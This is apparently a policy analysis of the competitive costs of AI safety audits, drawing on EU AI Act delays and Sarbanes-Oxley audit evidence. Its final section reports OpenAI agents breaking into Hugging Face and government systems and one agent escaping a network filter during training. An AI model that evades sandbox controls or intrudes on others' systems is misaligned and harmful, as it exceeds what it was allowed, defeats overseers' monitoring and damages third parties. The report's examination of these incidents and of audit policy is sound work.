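Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers, security testers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. They suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could summarize records that are too sensitive to share directly.

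These precautions should work for most records. But a company can't take back a valuable training method once a competitor has it, and an AI summary might leave out a detail the auditor needs. The objection is strongest against the deepest audits, in which outsiders see training data and model internals. An auditor who checks whether a committee approved a release needs to see few technical secrets.

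### Foreign rivals

Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla report, which estimated that the best closed American models were just over four months ahead of models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese. A four-week delay would take up about a quarter of that lead. However, a developer can keep training its next model while a release is postponed, so its technical lead need not shrink. It would have less time to sell a better product than anyone else's.

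Audit laws can miss foreign competitors even when they apply worldwide. A Chinese developer that gives its models away might earn less than $500 million a year and escape the Illinois duty, even if many people in Illinois use its models. China has its own rules, but its standard for chatbots mostly covers other risks. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and is planning a good deal of regulation, but rejects the idea that China's progress is the problem.

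American developers can't assume that Chinese ones will match their restraint. When Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development, China's foreign ministry accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives," and President Trump also rejected the idea, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*. These reactions are weaker evidence about audits than about a slowdown, because an industry-wide slowdown would delay developers far more than an audit would.

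Wang and Bequelin think the United States would lose a race to the bottom, because China's government can force companies to share data and pursue national goals without interference from courts or legislators. They argue that American companies can beat Chinese ones because of democratic oversight. Their argument is political, and they don't measure how oversight affects sales.

Some critics suspect that safety rules would benefit the largest American companies. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people in the debate sincerely believe in the risks, but that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper models. "They don't have huge moats," he said. If audits have high fixed costs, a large developer could gain from a requirement that its smaller rivals can barely afford. Legislators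 can limit this advantage by exempting developers below a revenue threshold, but then small developers with dangerous models go unaudited.

### What the EU postponed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that simplifies the EU's rules on AI, data and cybersecurity. It gave companies up to 16 more months to comply with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) claims the package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Eunews gives a narrower estimate of at least €225 million a year from lighter AI duties for small and medium-sized companies, including simpler technical documentation. Some of this relief extends to companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in turnover, according to WiredGov's *EU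 simplification agenda*.

The AI part of the package took effect on July 27, 2026. The National Law Review reported that it moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

The savings estimates are a poor guide to the cost of audits, because the €5 billion covers all three sets of rules and neither figure subtracts the harm that the postponed checks might have prevented. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis, says the proposal changed timing and procedure but not the main duties. The Commission also proposed giving the AI Office more power over systems built on general-purpose models.

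The omnibus proposal did address the complaint about small companies, by offering simpler rules for managing quality to all small and medium-sized companies. The AI Act had let only the very smallest businesses follow these rules. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, other start-ups would have faced a significant burden from their first day, which made the EU a less attractive place to launch.

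For the largest developers, the main dispute is still about the Code of Practice. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, told the IAPP that developers had won "important concessions" in the code and had no excuse not to follow it. He and several colleagues also complained that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament about significant changes to it.

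### Evidence from financial audits

The United States has argued about a similar duty for more than 20 years. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess its internal controls, the procedures that keep its financial reports accurate. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test those controls and report on the managers' assessment. The two sections are a little like an AI developer's own risk report and an outside review of it.

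Small companies paid much more for audits relative to their size. The table shows median audit fees from a 2006 GAO study, as reproduced in RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*

| Company's market value | Audit fees per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|
| $75 million or less | $1.14 |
| $75 million to $250 million | $0.56 |
| $250 million to $500 million | $0.40 |
| $500 million to $700 million | $0.30 |
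| $700 million to $1 billion | $0.25 |
| Over $1 billion | $0.13 |

Most companies in the first row didn't yet need an outside check of their controls, so their high fees mainly reflect the fixed costs of an ordinary audit. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reports that RAND researchers also said higher costs under the act had led more small companies to return to private ownership. The head of BIO, a biotechnology trade association, warned in *GAO Report Finds that Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance Costs are Disproportionately Higher* that section 404 would make many small companies choose between research and compliance.

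The smallest companies never had to comply with section 404(b). Regulators kept postponing their deadline, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. In 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. GAO examined 98 companies that lost an exemption between 2019 and 2023 and found that their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. The sample isn't representative of all public companies.

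An audit can also become more expensive even if the law stays the same. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. Officials replied that the auditing standard had not changed since 2007. An AI audit law could likewise become more burdensome if auditors and inspectors come to expect more evidence.

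#### What the exemptions did

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of those companies had weak controls and failed to report them. Because they left the problems unfixed, their operating performance was $719 million lower. Their market value also fell by a total of $935 million, later than it should have. Adding these two figures would overstate the harm, since a late fall in a share price partly shifts losses from earlier owners to later buyers. But the lower operating performance alone cost nearly twice what exempt companies saved in fees. Shareholders of all exempt companies gained from the lower fees, while only those of the misreporting companies bore the losses.

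A later exemption seems to have done less harm. In 2020 the US markets regulator, the SEC, exempted more companies with under $100 million in yearly revenue, and far fewer of them then paid for the outside check. But a 2024 working paper by McCallen and colleagues, which the SEC summarizes, found no significant difference between these companies and those that still had to have the check, in the weaknesses their managers reported or in the quality of their accounts. One possible reason is that companies and auditors had gained experience by then, and ordinary audits had also improved. Controls may also take years to weaken after the auditor stops testing them.

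Outside auditors miss many problems with companies' financial controls. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls at only 34% of these companies, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. At the rest, auditors had approved the controls and changed their opinion only after the problem became public.

#### A wider exemption

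In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting another 1,596 companies from auditor attestation, about 60% of those that still need it. Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* links the proposal to the SEC chair's aim to "Make IPOs Great Again" by persuading more companies to go public. About 81% of public companies would then qualify for lighter rules, but they account for only about 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. GAO found it unclear whether the lighter rules of 2012 had led more companies to go public.

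AFREF (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the proposal would harm investors and make raising money more expensive for companies. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that Congress meant the relief for new companies to be temporary, while the SEC would make it the permanent default for most companies. In 2011 the SEC's own staff studied companies with $75 million to $250 million in publicly held shares and found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Claims Journal's *Mid-size Companies Should Comply with Sarbanes-Oxley* (2011). Final rules may follow in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026).

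Coates and Srinivasan thought a full cost-benefit analysis of the Sarbanes-Oxley financial rules was still not feasible after a decade of data (*SOX after Ten Years*, 2014). AI audits are newer and harder to compare, so a precise estimate of their net effect on competitiveness would deserve little trust.

The accounting evidence supports lighter duties for small companies better than it supports shallow audits of large ones. It is a limited guide to AI, however, because a small company's false accounts mainly hurt its own investors and lenders, while a small developer's dangerous model could hurt people with no connection to the company. Legislators who exempt AI developers based on revenue alone may therefore leave out some of the risks they care about most.

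### Whether audits pay for themselves

A good audit can help a developer attract cautious customers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which AI risks insurance should cover, and to require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defense. A developer with a good audit could then win contracts that its unaudited rivals could not.

There is some evidence from finance that audits can pay for themselves. In a 2009 study cited by the SEC, the cost of raising money from shareholders fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average for companies that had reported weak controls and then received a clean opinion from their auditor. But in 2024, fewer than 6% of the companies exempt from this outside check chose to pay for it. If it usually paid for itself, more of them would probably have bought it.

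The SEC cautions that managers may ignore benefits that go to people outside the company, such as greater confidence in the whole market. The same is probably true of AI audits, so developers will buy too few of them unless a law or a customer requires more.

A shared audit requirement also removes a disadvantage for careful companies. If one developer holds back a model for four weeks of outside testing and its rival doesn't, the rival may take its customers. If both have to wait, the delay gives neither an advantage over the other. This applies only to competitors under the same rule, so it doesn't answer the objection about foreign developers.

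Some companies will also try to stay just below the threshold. Studies cited by the SEC found unusually many companies just under the limits for stricter financial rules, and some had stayed there by borrowing money instead of selling shares. One study found that companies had almost stopped doing this at the $75 million limit after 2009. An AI developer could similarly end a training run just short of 10²⁶ operations, though its model might be weaker.

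### The cost of finding faults late

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how much time a developer can lose without an audit. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July and also compromised systems belonging to the Australian and Canadian governments, according to Tom's Hardware. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. The two-week pause was about as long as many of the pre-release testing windows given to outside evaluators.

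In September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

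An audit might have prevented the first pause, but only if it had covered the systems in which OpenAI tested unreleased agents. METR and Redwood began reviewing OpenAI's monitoring only after the attack on Hugging Face. A similar review in the spring could have found weaknesses in time, or it could have missed the one that mattered, as Anthropic and Irregular did with their own test system.

It is harder to argue that an audit would have prevented the September pause. The agent escaped about six weeks after the METR and Redwood review ended. By then, OpenAI knew that its agents could break out of tests. The review covered monitoring, but an auditor would also have had to test the network filter and retest it whenever OpenAI changed it.

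If the faults had been found earlier, OpenAI could have planned the repairs around its release schedule, and Hugging Face might have avoided a break-in. The repairs would still have taken time, and OpenAI might have had to stop some training to make them.
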